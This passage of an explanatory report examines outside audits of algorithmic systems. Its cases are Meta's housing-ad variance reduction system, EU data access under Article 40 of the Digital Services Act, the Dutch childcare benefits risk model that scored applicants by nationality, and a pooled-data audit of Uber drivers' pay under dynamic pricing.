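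The reviewer could recalculate the variances from totals that Meta supplied, but it had no access to the underlying data and ran no ads of its own. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report an independent test, which the settlement lacked, in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as golf, hair care and insurance, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on.

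The variance by race was above 10 points in all 18 tests without the system, but below 10 in all of them with it, and below 5 in 15. Gender variance was already below 5 points in 15 of the 18 tests without the system. The researchers did not know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads with the system on. That makes the system look more accurate than the researchers could prove from their data, but the system clearly made the audiences for very different ads more alike.

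The correction also reduced the number of people who saw the ads. For the same $20 budget, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six tests of an ad for a hair product, both groups compared saw the ad less often. A smaller gap between groups does not help someone looking for a flat if fewer people in every group see the listing. The compliance data did not include costs, so a reviewer who received only the variances could not have noticed this.

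Imana and colleagues also identified two ways to meet the targets without giving people equal opportunities:

- **The targets count views, not people.** If Meta showed an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half the views would go to each sex. With an eligible ratio of 50%, the variance would be zero.
- **The targets count every ad equally.** In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers did not find that Meta had done so.

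Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. In a small test, it worked much less well for those ads. The researchers ran the hair product ad under each label. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience without the system, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job or credit label. The difference suggests that legal targets mattered more than the technology.

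A letter from the US government to the judge set 27 June 2026 as the end of the settlement and of court supervision. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system for housing ads, meet the targets or pay for outside reviews. Outsiders can still check whether the system is working by buying pairs of test ads, provided that Meta still lets advertisers switch it on through the housing label.

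### Rulings on job ads in the Netherlands and France

The US settlement did not cover Europe, where two equality bodies ruled on Facebook's job ads in 2025. Both cases drew on test ads run by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found that Facebook showed ads for stereotypically male jobs mostly to men and ads for stereotypically female jobs mostly to women.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion and called the system indirect discrimination, which does not require intent to treat women differently. Under EU equality law, once complainants present facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that it did not discriminate. Test ads can supply those facts even though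 they don't reveal the cause inside the algorithm.

Neither body can fine Meta or force it to change the algorithm. Their rulings can still help complainants in court, and they show that outside tests can be enough to shift the burden of explanation to Meta.

### Applying for data under Article 40

Researchers have lost some of the tools they used to study platforms. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its research data feed in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act replaces part of this voluntary access with a legal duty on platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month.

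The article creates two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. This route is open to non-profit groups as well as universities. For internal data, the researcher needs approval from a regulator:

1. **The researcher applies.** Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they can keep the data secure and that they need the data they ask for. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
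2. **A national regulator decides.** Each member state has a digital services coordinator. The one in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision, which for Facebook means Ireland. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, but it gives only an initial assessment.
3. **The regulator sends the platform a request.** The research must help to explain a "systemic risk" in the EU or assess what the platform is doing about one. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.
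4. **The platform complies or objects.** It has 15 days to ask for a change, and only two grounds for doing so. Either it does not have the data, or access would create significant risks to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request.
5. **The regulator rules on the objection.** It has another 15 days to accept the platform's alternative or keep the original request.

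The internal route could not open until the European Commission settled the details in a delegated act, a set of supplementary rules. The Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October. Researchers apply through a central online portal, and the regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send a request to the platform. Platforms have to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for. Regulators can require a secure environment for sensitive data instead of a file transfer. The act's examples of suitable data include ad targeting, recommendations and the results of tests on new features.

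A researcher studying job ads could therefore ask how many men and women were eligible for each ad, what the relevance model predicted and who finally saw it. The answers would provide most of the information that researchers can't get by buying ads. They might not include ethnicity, because a platform that has never recorded or estimated its European users' ethnicity can truthfully reply that it doesn't have the data. The article also doesn't give researchers a right to run experiments on the live system.

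### Disputes and enforcement

The two sides disagree about what counts as data, which neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated act defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by interpreting "data" narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. Under that interpretation, researchers would get totals like those from Amsterdam, but not the internal documents or individual predictions that might explain a gap.

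The Commission's enforcement has so far centred on public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get such data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, misleading account verification and an inadequate archive of ads. This was its first decision that a company had broken the Act. X's terms had barred eligible researchers from scraping public data, so the decision also supports one of the older outside methods.

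In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the Act's list of very large services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a report on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. Weller considered Article 40 helpful but imperfect. Regulators were still introducing the procedure to researchers more than a year after it opened. Slovenia's regulator, for example, scheduled an information session for 2 December 2026 (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*).

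## The Dutch childcare benefits case and the powers of data protection regulators

Under Article 40, researchers have to persuade a regulator to order data from a platform, whereas data protection regulators can demand data for their own investigations. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, used this power against the national tax administration. The administration had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The regulator established how the administration had used nationality to select people for checks. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later measured how much more often the administration had selected people of foreign origin.

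### A risk model that counted nationality

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax administration pays it in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. From 2013, it used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check before payment. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation report by the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains how the model worked.

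The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and the childcare provider, and produced a risk score between 0 and 1. One employee said staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, but the administration said staff checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 and then the next highest. Staff could not see which indicators had raised a score.

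One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it received a higher score, whatever their nationality. Lacking Dutch nationality could not trigger a check by itself, but it could in combination with other indicators. The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Press reports often did not make this clear. The Associated Press (2020), for example, reported that the tax office had targeted people for holding double nationality.

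A high score could delay a family's payment while staff asked for documents. The worst harm came later, according to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). If staff decided that a family had received too much, they at first had no legal discretion to reduce the debt. Parents normally had 24 months to repay. They could ask for a repayment plan based on their means unless their file was labelled "intent or gross negligence". If they did not pay, the administration could take money from their wages or bank accounts and seize their possessions.

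From at least 2012 to 2019, the administration applied that label automatically to debts above a set amount. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received it, and a later sample suggested that about 94% of the labels were unjustified.

Some of these families came to the administration's attention through the risk model, others through investigations of whole childcare agencies or through a rule that selected people who received large amounts.

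### Why internal measures gave no warning

The administration retrained the model regularly and kept the indicators that helped to predict incorrect applications. Nationality was one of these indicators until October 2018, when the administration removed it because it no longer improved the predictions, not because anyone had judged it unfair.

An indicator can be both predictive and discriminatory. Suppose 4% of Dutch applicants and 6% of non-Dutch applicants make errors. A model that uses nationality may then find more errors per check, but it also gives higher risk scores to the 94% of non-Dutch applicants who made no error.

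The label also did not separate fraud from honest mistakes. The director of the benefits department said the model was meant to catch errors early, so that parents would not face large repayments later. No measure of its predictions could show whether the checks prevented such repayments or led to ruinous debts. Counting the people labelled with intent or gross negligence would have been no better, because that label often reflected the size of the debt rather than what the parent had done.

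Appeals did not expose the problem either. The highest administrative court accepted the strict recovery of debts until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed more consideration of the consequences for parents.

### How the regulator investigated

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection regulator carry out audits, obtain all the personal data it needs and order organisations to supply information. The regulator can also enter premises and inspect equipment, subject to national procedural rules.

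The Dutch investigation began with a tip in April 2017 that the tax administration was recording applicants' second nationalities in spreadsheets. In July the administration replied that it held no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator's chairman later said the tax administration had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

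The regulator made four written demands for information and visited the administration's offices in April 2019 and January 2020. Investigators interviewed the director and current and former staff, and looked at the computer systems. They also obtained the model's training results and eight scorecards, which listed its indicators and the points for each. These documents contradicted the 2017 letter. The regulator found three kinds of violation:

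| Practice | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the second nationality of Dutch citizens | Unlawful | Dutch nationality was enough to establish eligibility |
| Using non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator | Unlawful and discriminatory | A more precise indicator was possible |
| Using nationality to look for organised fraud | Unlawful and discriminatory | The administration could not show that it was necessary |

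The administration defended its use of nationality because only people living legally in the Netherlands could receive the benefit. But the indicator did not measure legal residence. It raised the scores of a German registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit, although both could be eligible. The regulator pointed out that the model could have checked registration and permits instead.

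While looking for organised fraud, staff requested data on 6,047 applicants in a case that targeted Ghanaian nationals. They recorded no link between nationality and abuse of the benefit in their analysis. Nationality was also a standard field in the template for data requests, so it appeared in all 213 requests made between May 2018 and February 2019, whether or not anyone had asked for it.

The regulator considered these practices discriminatory if they treated comparable people differently, to their disadvantage and without an objective justification. It did not need to calculate error rates or selection rates, because documents obtained through outside-the-box access showed that the model added risk points for nationality.

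Missing records limited the regulator's findings. The administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm the indicator's use only from that date. The administration had also deleted the results of monthly counts of applications by nationality, and the regulator could not establish when those counts stopped.

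The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021)). The fine was a record, and the regulator departed from its usual policy of capping fines at €1 million per breach (Out-Law News' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*). A further fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters known as FSV (Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)). The tax administration had used FSV until February 2020 to record both proven and suspected fraud (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022). The list included almost 250,000 people.

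### How the Institute measured the effect

The regulator had shown that nationality affected the scores, but not how many more checks people of foreign origin faced. The Institute took up that question after dozens of parents complained to it. It demanded records on all 527,838 people who received childcare benefit in 2014 and all 664,036 who received it in 2018.

Zaccour and colleagues cite this analysis as an audit based only on group totals, but the Institute reports that its researchers analysed individual records at the tax administration's offices, on laptops the administration provided. They did not have confusion matrices, because the data showed whom the administration had selected but not whether those people had made errors.

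The Institute counted people as of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or had come to the Netherlands after 1 January 1989. It counted everyone else as of Dutch origin. The table shows the share of each group affected by each practice.

| Practice | Dutch origin, 2014 | Foreign origin, 2014 | Dutch origin, 2018 | Foreign origin, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
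| Selection by the risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 0.16% | 0.91% |
| Selection because of a high benefit amount | 0.48% | 2.63% | 0.61% | 2.13% |
| Investigation of organised fraud | 0.07% | 1.05% | Ended | Ended |
| Check before the final settlement | 10.37% | 16.56% | 17.82% | 21.17% |
| Any of these checks | 11.03% | 21.38% | 18.33% | 23.02% |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 0.48% | 3.25% | 0.05% | 0.27% |
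| Entry in FSV at any time | 1.59% | 7.82% | 1.27% | 4.77% |

The Institute expressed the gaps as odds ratios. A group's odds of selection are the share selected divided by the share not selected, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. For all checks in 2014, the odds ratio was 2.19, which the Institute described as people of foreign origin being selected 2.19 times as often. That slightly overstates the gap, because the shares selected were 21.38% and 11.03%, a ratio of 1.94. For rare events such as selection by the risk model, the odds ratio and the ratio of shares are nearly the same.

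The figures also show that deleting the nationality indicator would not have made selection equal. The model counted people with dual nationality as Dutch, yet in 2014 it selected 1.43% of them, more than four times the share for people of Dutch origin. Other indicators must have raised their scores. These may have been proxies for origin, or the groups may have differed in ways that affected the risk of errors. Either explanation could also apply to the gap in selection for high benefit amounts, since that rule used the amount and not nationality.

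The gaps remained when the Institute compared people who used the same type of childcare, were of the same sex or had a similar number of children. Among parents who used only childminders in 2014, for example, the administration checked 19% of those of foreign origin and 8% of those of Dutch origin. But the Institute considered these factors one at a time and did not investigate what caused the gaps. It also lacked the data on errors needed to calculate false positive rates.

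Some of the data were also unreliable. Officials had recorded intent or gross negligence in free-text notes, so the Institute's search could have missed some cases and wrongly included others.

### From statistics to a legal presumption

Under EU case law, statistics can support a presumption of indirect discrimination if a practice affects a considerably higher percentage of one group, or if a smaller gap persists over a long period. The Institute found large gaps for most practices. For checks before the final settlement, the gap was smaller but appeared in both years. The Institute concluded that every parent of foreign origin who had complained could rely on this presumption. The tax administration then had to prove in each case that the difference had nothing to do with origin or that its methods were justified.

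This matters because a parent, like a rejected job applicant, could not have produced such figures alone. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, notes that the operator may not know of such a gap either. Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020), in *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, add that EU discrimination law generally gives people no right to access the data or model when they only suspect discrimination.

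The two Dutch bodies disagreed on what kind of discrimination had occurred. The regulator found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of discrimination by race. The Institute treated a distinction between people of Dutch and foreign origin as one of race, which Dutch equality law defines broadly. It could hear the complaints only on that view, because in matters of social protection it can consider only discrimination by race.

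### What an impact assessment could have shown

Both investigations came after the harm. The GDPR also requires operators to look for harm in advance. Under Article 35, an operator must write a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. It has to take four steps:

1. Describe the planned processing and its purpose.
2. Assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.
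3. Assess the risks to the people concerned.
4. Set out measures to reduce those risks.

The operator must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people affected. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the operator must consult the regulator before starting.

The duty to carry out an assessment took effect only in May 2018, when the tax administration had been using its model for about five years. An honest assessment could still have revealed the problem with the nationality indicator. The second step would have required staff to explain why the model needed nationality. If they had answered that eligibility depends on legal residence, the next question would have been why the model did not check that instead. The third step would have led them to consider what happened to families after a check, which the model's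 performance figures did not measure.

But the operator writes the assessment, so the result depends on what its staff know and are willing to admit. The administration told its regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people. An assessment based on the same belief would have repeated the mistake. The GDPR does not require operators to publish their assessments, so outsiders can seldom correct such errors. An assessment written before launch also can't measure how a system will treat real applicants. Staff might have spotted the nationality indicator while writing one, but they would have needed data on applicants' origin to discover the gap in selection for high benefit amounts.

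### The data that can both cause and reveal discrimination

The regulator objected to the administration's records of second nationalities, which covered 1.4 million people in May 2018. By July 2020 the administration reported that it had deleted these records from its systems, apart from temporary duplicates that arose when someone became Dutch. But the Institute needed second nationalities to discover that the model selected dual nationals so often. That part of the analysis was possible only because the administration could still supply the data in 2021, as it had stood in January 2015.

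Article 9 of the GDPR makes this problem harder for some characteristics than for others. It generally bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things. The exceptions include explicit consent, and laws that allow processing for reasons of substantial public interest or for research and statistics. Article 9 does not list sex, age or nationality. The regulator decided that nationality can reveal ethnic origin in some contexts but did not do so in this case.

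The tax administration therefore could not cite Article 9 as the reason it failed to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It lawfully held each applicant's current nationality to determine eligibility, although it would have needed a legal basis for using that data in a test. An operator that wants to test for bias by ethnicity or disability faces a much higher barrier.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 created an exception for this purpose. Article 10 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used to decide on public benefits, to process these sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to limit access to the data, delete them after correcting the bias and not share them with other parties. The ban on sharing protects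 privacy but could prevent an external auditor from repeating the test.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them, and to systems outside the high-risk category. This proposal led to the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act.

Whatever the legal basis, data used for a test can be kept separate from data used to make decisions. *Voorkom discriminatie door risicoprofilering*, a Dutch guide to preventing discrimination in risk profiling, tells organisations to stop immediately if a profile uses skin colour, migration background or origin. That rule concerns the criteria for selecting people, so it does not rule out a separate test file that neither the model nor the caseworkers can use. At the tax administration, by contrast, ordinary caseworkers could look up second nationalities until July 2019.

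### Testing without asking the operator to hold the data

A trusted third party can hold the sensitive data instead. The operator sends it a list of the people selected, and the third party links the list to its own records and returns only totals. National statistics offices are well placed to do this. Statistics Netherlands found, for example, that almost half of the applicants officially recognised as victims of the benefits scandal were born outside the Netherlands. That share alone does not prove unequal treatment, because it has to be compared with the share among all applicants. The method works only for characteristics the third party has on record.

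Another option is to ask people to volunteer their ethnicity. This gives them control over the data, but those who answer may not be typical. Suppose an agency flags 200 of 1,000 minority applicants, or 20%. If half of the unflagged applicants answer the survey but only a quarter of the flagged ones do, the survey will include 400 unflagged people and 50 flagged ones, and the rate will appear to be 11%. Parents whom an agency has accused of fraud have good reason not to tell it more about themselves, so a survey by an independent body may work better.

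Auditors can also infer ethnicity from names or postcodes, as Meta does for its housing ads in the United States. Names are less reliable when people take a spouse's surname or when groups share surnames, and postcodes are a poor guide to an individual's ethnicity in mixed neighbourhoods. If these errors are unrelated to selection, they usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an agency selects 10% of 1,000 minority applicants and 5% of 4,000 others. If the method misclassifies 20% of the minority applicants and 10% of the others, the measured rates are 8.3% and 5.3%, so the gap appears to be 3 percentage points instead of 5.

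The errors can also exaggerate a gap. If caseworkers are suspicious of foreign-sounding names, a method based on names will pick out the members of a minority who face the most suspicion and miss those who face less.

The Institute also inferred people's origin when it grouped them. It used the date of arrival because people who had become Dutch might still be recognisable as immigrants, for instance by name. But it counted the Dutch-born children of immigrants as of Dutch origin if they had only Dutch nationality, and it counted Dutch citizens who moved to the Netherlands after 1989 as of foreign origin.

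### Whether regulators have the capacity

Hacker and colleagues welcomed the GDPR's audit powers in 2020 but called data protection regulators "notoriously under-resourced" and doubted that all of them had the skills to audit complex systems. The Dutch investigation somewhat supports this concern. The report came more than three years after the first tip, and the fine came 16 months after the report. The false answer of July 2017 went uncorrected for almost two years.

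The regulator also limited the scope of its investigation so that it could publish its findings promptly. It left out another use of nationality that the administration disclosed in June 2020, a weekly search of applications from internet addresses in certain countries. It also declined to extend the investigation to other parts of the tax administration, where officials had found more risk models that used nationality.

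The regulator has since done some of that wider work. In July 2025 it completed an investigation of a database called RAM and six similar systems, according to a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2025)). RAM combined tax, benefits and fraud records and calculated scores for individual people and businesses. The regulator concluded that the administration had used RAM to process personal data unlawfully. In March 2026, as part of intensified supervision, the regulator reassessed how the administration organises its privacy work (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026)).

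These cases show that a regulator can investigate a large operator repeatedly. But they concern one administration after a national scandal, so they are weak evidence that regulators could find a similar problem elsewhere without a tip. The regulator warned in its annual report for 2023 that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

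A regulator with limited staff can make the operator do more of the testing. In August 2025 the Dutch regulator urged the tax administration to draw up a plan for checking its automated selection tools against the GDPR (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). Such a plan could cover many more tools than the regulator could examine alone. But after the false answer in 2017, the regulator has good reason to repeat some of the tests on the original data.

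## Uber drivers who pooled the data they obtained from the company

The Dutch regulator could order the tax administration to hand over its records. Individuals can request only their own data, but they can combine what they receive. In Britain, 258 Uber drivers pooled their records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The resulting audit, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, found that drivers earned less per hour after Uber changed how it set fares and pay in 2023, and that Uber kept a larger share of expensive fares than of cheap ones.

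### Fares that drivers could no longer see

When Uber started in the UK, a fare depended on a trip's distance and duration. Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%, so any driver who knew the fare could work out their pay. In February 2023 the company announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the whole country. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

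Drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, but not what the passenger will pay. Uber removed fares from drivers' weekly statements and barred drivers from asking passengers. One driver had asked a passenger and learned that the passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Around the start of 2025, Uber began telling drivers its average share for the week, but still not its share of each trip.

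### From access requests to a shared dataset

Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and three colleagues at the University of Oxford worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group that helps gig workers obtain their data. They built the dataset in five steps:

1. Each driver signs an affidavit that lets Worker Info Exchange make access requests and receive the replies on the driver's behalf.
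2. Worker Info Exchange sends the request to Uber. The audit used replies that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024.
3. Uber returns 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems.
4. A program cleans the tables and joins them. It runs on a laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office that only a senior member of staff can use.
5. Before the researchers receive the data, another program removes names, email addresses and other sensitive details, and replaces each driver's Uber ID with a code. The driver and Worker Info Exchange can trace the code back to a person, but the researchers cannot.

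Joining the tables was difficult because Uber listed trips and payments separately and gave no trip number to connect them, so the researchers matched them by time. In February 2022, when Uber changed its payment system after a court ruling, a field called "original fare" stopped matching what passengers had paid. The field became usable again in February 2023. The audit therefore has no data on Uber's share of fares for the year just before dynamic pricing.

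Drivers helped decide what to measure. At a session with 15 of them, the researchers showed charts of the data and asked what mattered. Drivers wanted to know how much of each fare Uber kept and whether they were spending more time waiting for work. Some suspected that the algorithm offered them fewer trips after they turned one down. The researchers based their measures on these concerns instead of group parity metrics, which would not have captured a change that affected most drivers.

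Drivers who choose an audit's measures could favour ones that make the company look bad. The researchers reduced this risk by also reporting pay under Uber's preferred definition of working time, and by publishing their code and the data behind the analysis.

### Two meanings of an hour's work

Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's decision that working time also includes waiting, as long as the driver is logged in and available, but Uber still does not pay drivers for that time.

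Suppose Samira logs in for eight hours. She spends three and a half hours carrying passengers, one hour driving to collect them and three and a half hours waiting, and she earns £126.

| | Hours counted | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition | 4.5 | £28.00 |
| Tribunal's definition | 8 | £15.75 |

The next day she makes the same trips for the same money but waits an hour longer. Her hourly pay is still £28 under Uber's definition but falls to £14 under the tribunal's. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

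The researchers calculated Uber's share of a fare as

Uber's share = (passenger's fare − driver's pay) / passenger's fare

They also measured the average hours per day that drivers spent waiting, and tested how well past trips predicted what later trips would pay.

### Lower pay and a bigger cut of expensive trips

The table compares results before and after dynamic pricing. The pay figures cover the year before and the year after the change and are adjusted for inflation. The pre-change data on Uber's share and its revenue per hour end in February 2022.

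| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per hour of trips, after driver pay | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Hourly pay fell by 14% under the tribunal's definition, which counts waiting time, but only 3% under Uber's, which does not, so most of the loss came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. The ratio of the two hourly figures suggests that drivers were on a job for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. In most months since 2023, they spent longer waiting than carrying passengers.

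TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that many drivers earn less than the minimum wage after expenses. That may be true, but the audit did not measure drivers' expenses.

Uber's average share stayed at 25% while its revenue per hour rose by 38%. Both can happen if the company takes a larger percentage of the fare on expensive trips than on cheap ones. Suppose a driver makes two trips, with fares of £10 and £50. If Uber takes 25% of each, it keeps £2.50 and £12.50, or £15 in total. If it takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, the average of the two percentages is still 25%, but Uber keeps £1 and £20, or £21 in total.

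In the drivers' data, the higher the fare, the larger Uber's percentage tended to be and the less the driver earned per minute. Uber took 50% or more of the fare on some trips. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, and these losses lowered its average percentage. Only 46% of drivers kept an average of at least 75% of the fare, their share under the old system.

The 38% increase in revenue does not measure profit, because it leaves out Uber's other costs. The earlier period includes the pandemic, and the paper mentions adjusting pay for inflation but not this revenue, so general price rises may explain part of the increase. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that passengers were paying higher fares, but the paper does not give average fares before and after the change.

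### Differences between drivers

To compare the same people over time, the researchers looked at the 114 drivers with data for every month from February 2022 to February 2024. These drivers' average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. The paper says this drop was larger than the one among all drivers. That conflicts with the tribunal figures in the table, unless the figures for the 114 drivers are unadjusted for inflation.

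Of the 114 drivers, 93 earned less per hour after dynamic pricing and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar pay before the change, but it diverged afterward. Some divergence was inevitable, because the researchers had sorted drivers by whether their pay rose or fell. Sorting them the same way for an earlier year would have shown how much divergence was normal.

It is not clear why some drivers did better. TaxiPoint describes them as mainly newer or part-time drivers, but among the 114 drivers, the researchers found no clear difference in experience or hours worked. The drivers who did better had accepted slightly more of the trips Uber offered them. This fits the suspicion that the algorithm penalizes refusals, but drivers who receive better offers also have more reason to accept them.

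### Whether pay became less predictable

Drivers complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. The researchers tested this by training models to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip, including its distance, duration and time of day. They scored the predictions using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

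A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023, the year Uber introduced dynamic pricing. The researchers concluded that drivers' experience might no longer help them. But a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on trips from 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new patterns.

The audit's weakest finding is that models trained on data from before 2022 consistently predicted pay in 2023 and 2024 poorly. But in the paper's own results, a model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024, so many of the old patterns must have survived. A score as low as −54 may come from a technical problem, such as a change in how Uber recorded one of the inputs. The meaning of the fare field changed twice in this period, but it is unclear from the paper whether the models used it.

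### Why Uber's metrics or one driver's file would not reveal this

A ride-hailing company might judge its matching algorithm by how quickly cars reach passengers. Pickups are faster when more drivers are waiting, because one is more likely to be nearby. One driver pointed out at the session that having all of them on the road at once costs Uber nothing. The time drivers spend waiting can therefore make the service look better while lowering their hourly pay.

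Uber might judge its pricing algorithm by how well it predicts which offers people will accept, but that accuracy does not depend on how Uber and the driver divide the fare. Suppose the algorithm correctly predicts that a passenger will accept a fare of £30 and that a driver will make the trip for £15. Its predictions would have been just as accurate if it had offered the driver £22.50 and correctly predicted that the driver would accept.

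Drivers can calculate their hourly pay from their own files, but those files don't show what other drivers earned. Any of the 21 whose pay rose could have concluded that dynamic pricing was an improvement, and a driver whose pay fell could not have known whether other drivers' pay had also fallen or business had been slow in one part of the city. When the press reported that Uber had taken as much as 47% of a fare, the company replied that such figures did not hold when averaged over a week. Data from many drivers' trips were needed to show that the average was stable even though Uber took a larger cut of expensive fares.

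Pooled data can also correct what workers believe. In Colorado, researchers and a drivers' union used a tool called FairFare to collect data from thousands of rides. The companies kept an average of about 30% of the fare, less than drivers and the union had expected, according to Princeton University's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*. But the companies' share of individual fares ranged from about 10% to 80%. Examples of very high shares helped win support for a state law, signed in June 2024, that requires companies to disclose the fare and the driver's pay after each trip.

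### Limits of the drivers' data

The 258 drivers were volunteers from among the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK, and people who are unhappy with Uber may be more likely to join such a project. The paper describes the sample as slightly younger than other drivers, but in one of its comparisons about 58% of the sample were under 40, compared with 32% of all private hire drivers in London. An earlier study, co-written by an Uber employee, put the figure for Uber drivers at 52%.

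Data from volunteers can still be strong evidence that something happens. If Uber took half the fare on some of these drivers' trips, that shows it happened, however unusual the drivers were. The sample is less reliable for estimating how much the average driver lost. It also probably includes few drivers who quit before the data requests began, so the figures for earlier years mostly describe those who stayed.

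The timing of the fall in pay does not prove that dynamic pricing caused it. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed in the same period, and drivers at the session blamed a recruitment drive for the longer waits. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London before some other areas, so drivers elsewhere could have served as a comparison group, like the similar hospital in the cancer example. But Uber did not announce when it introduced dynamic pricing in each region, and most drivers in the sample worked in London.

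The researchers are more confident that dynamic pricing caused Uber's share to vary from trip to trip. This is likely, because the company had previously advertised a fixed commission. But a year of fares was missing, so they could not check whether the share had already begun to vary in 2022.

Uber decided what to record, and the files contain nothing about how the algorithm chose which driver to offer a trip. They also leave out harms that happen away from the app. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp collected accounts from 11 platform workers for the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions. Khurram, an Uber driver, said he now worked 12 hours a day instead of 10 and slept at least two hours less. Mehmet, another driver, suspected that Uber limited his earnings, because they stayed about the same when his hours changed. Eleven accounts are too few to show how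 common these experiences are, but they can suggest what to look for. For example, pooled data could be used to test Mehmet's suspicion, although the audit did not do so.

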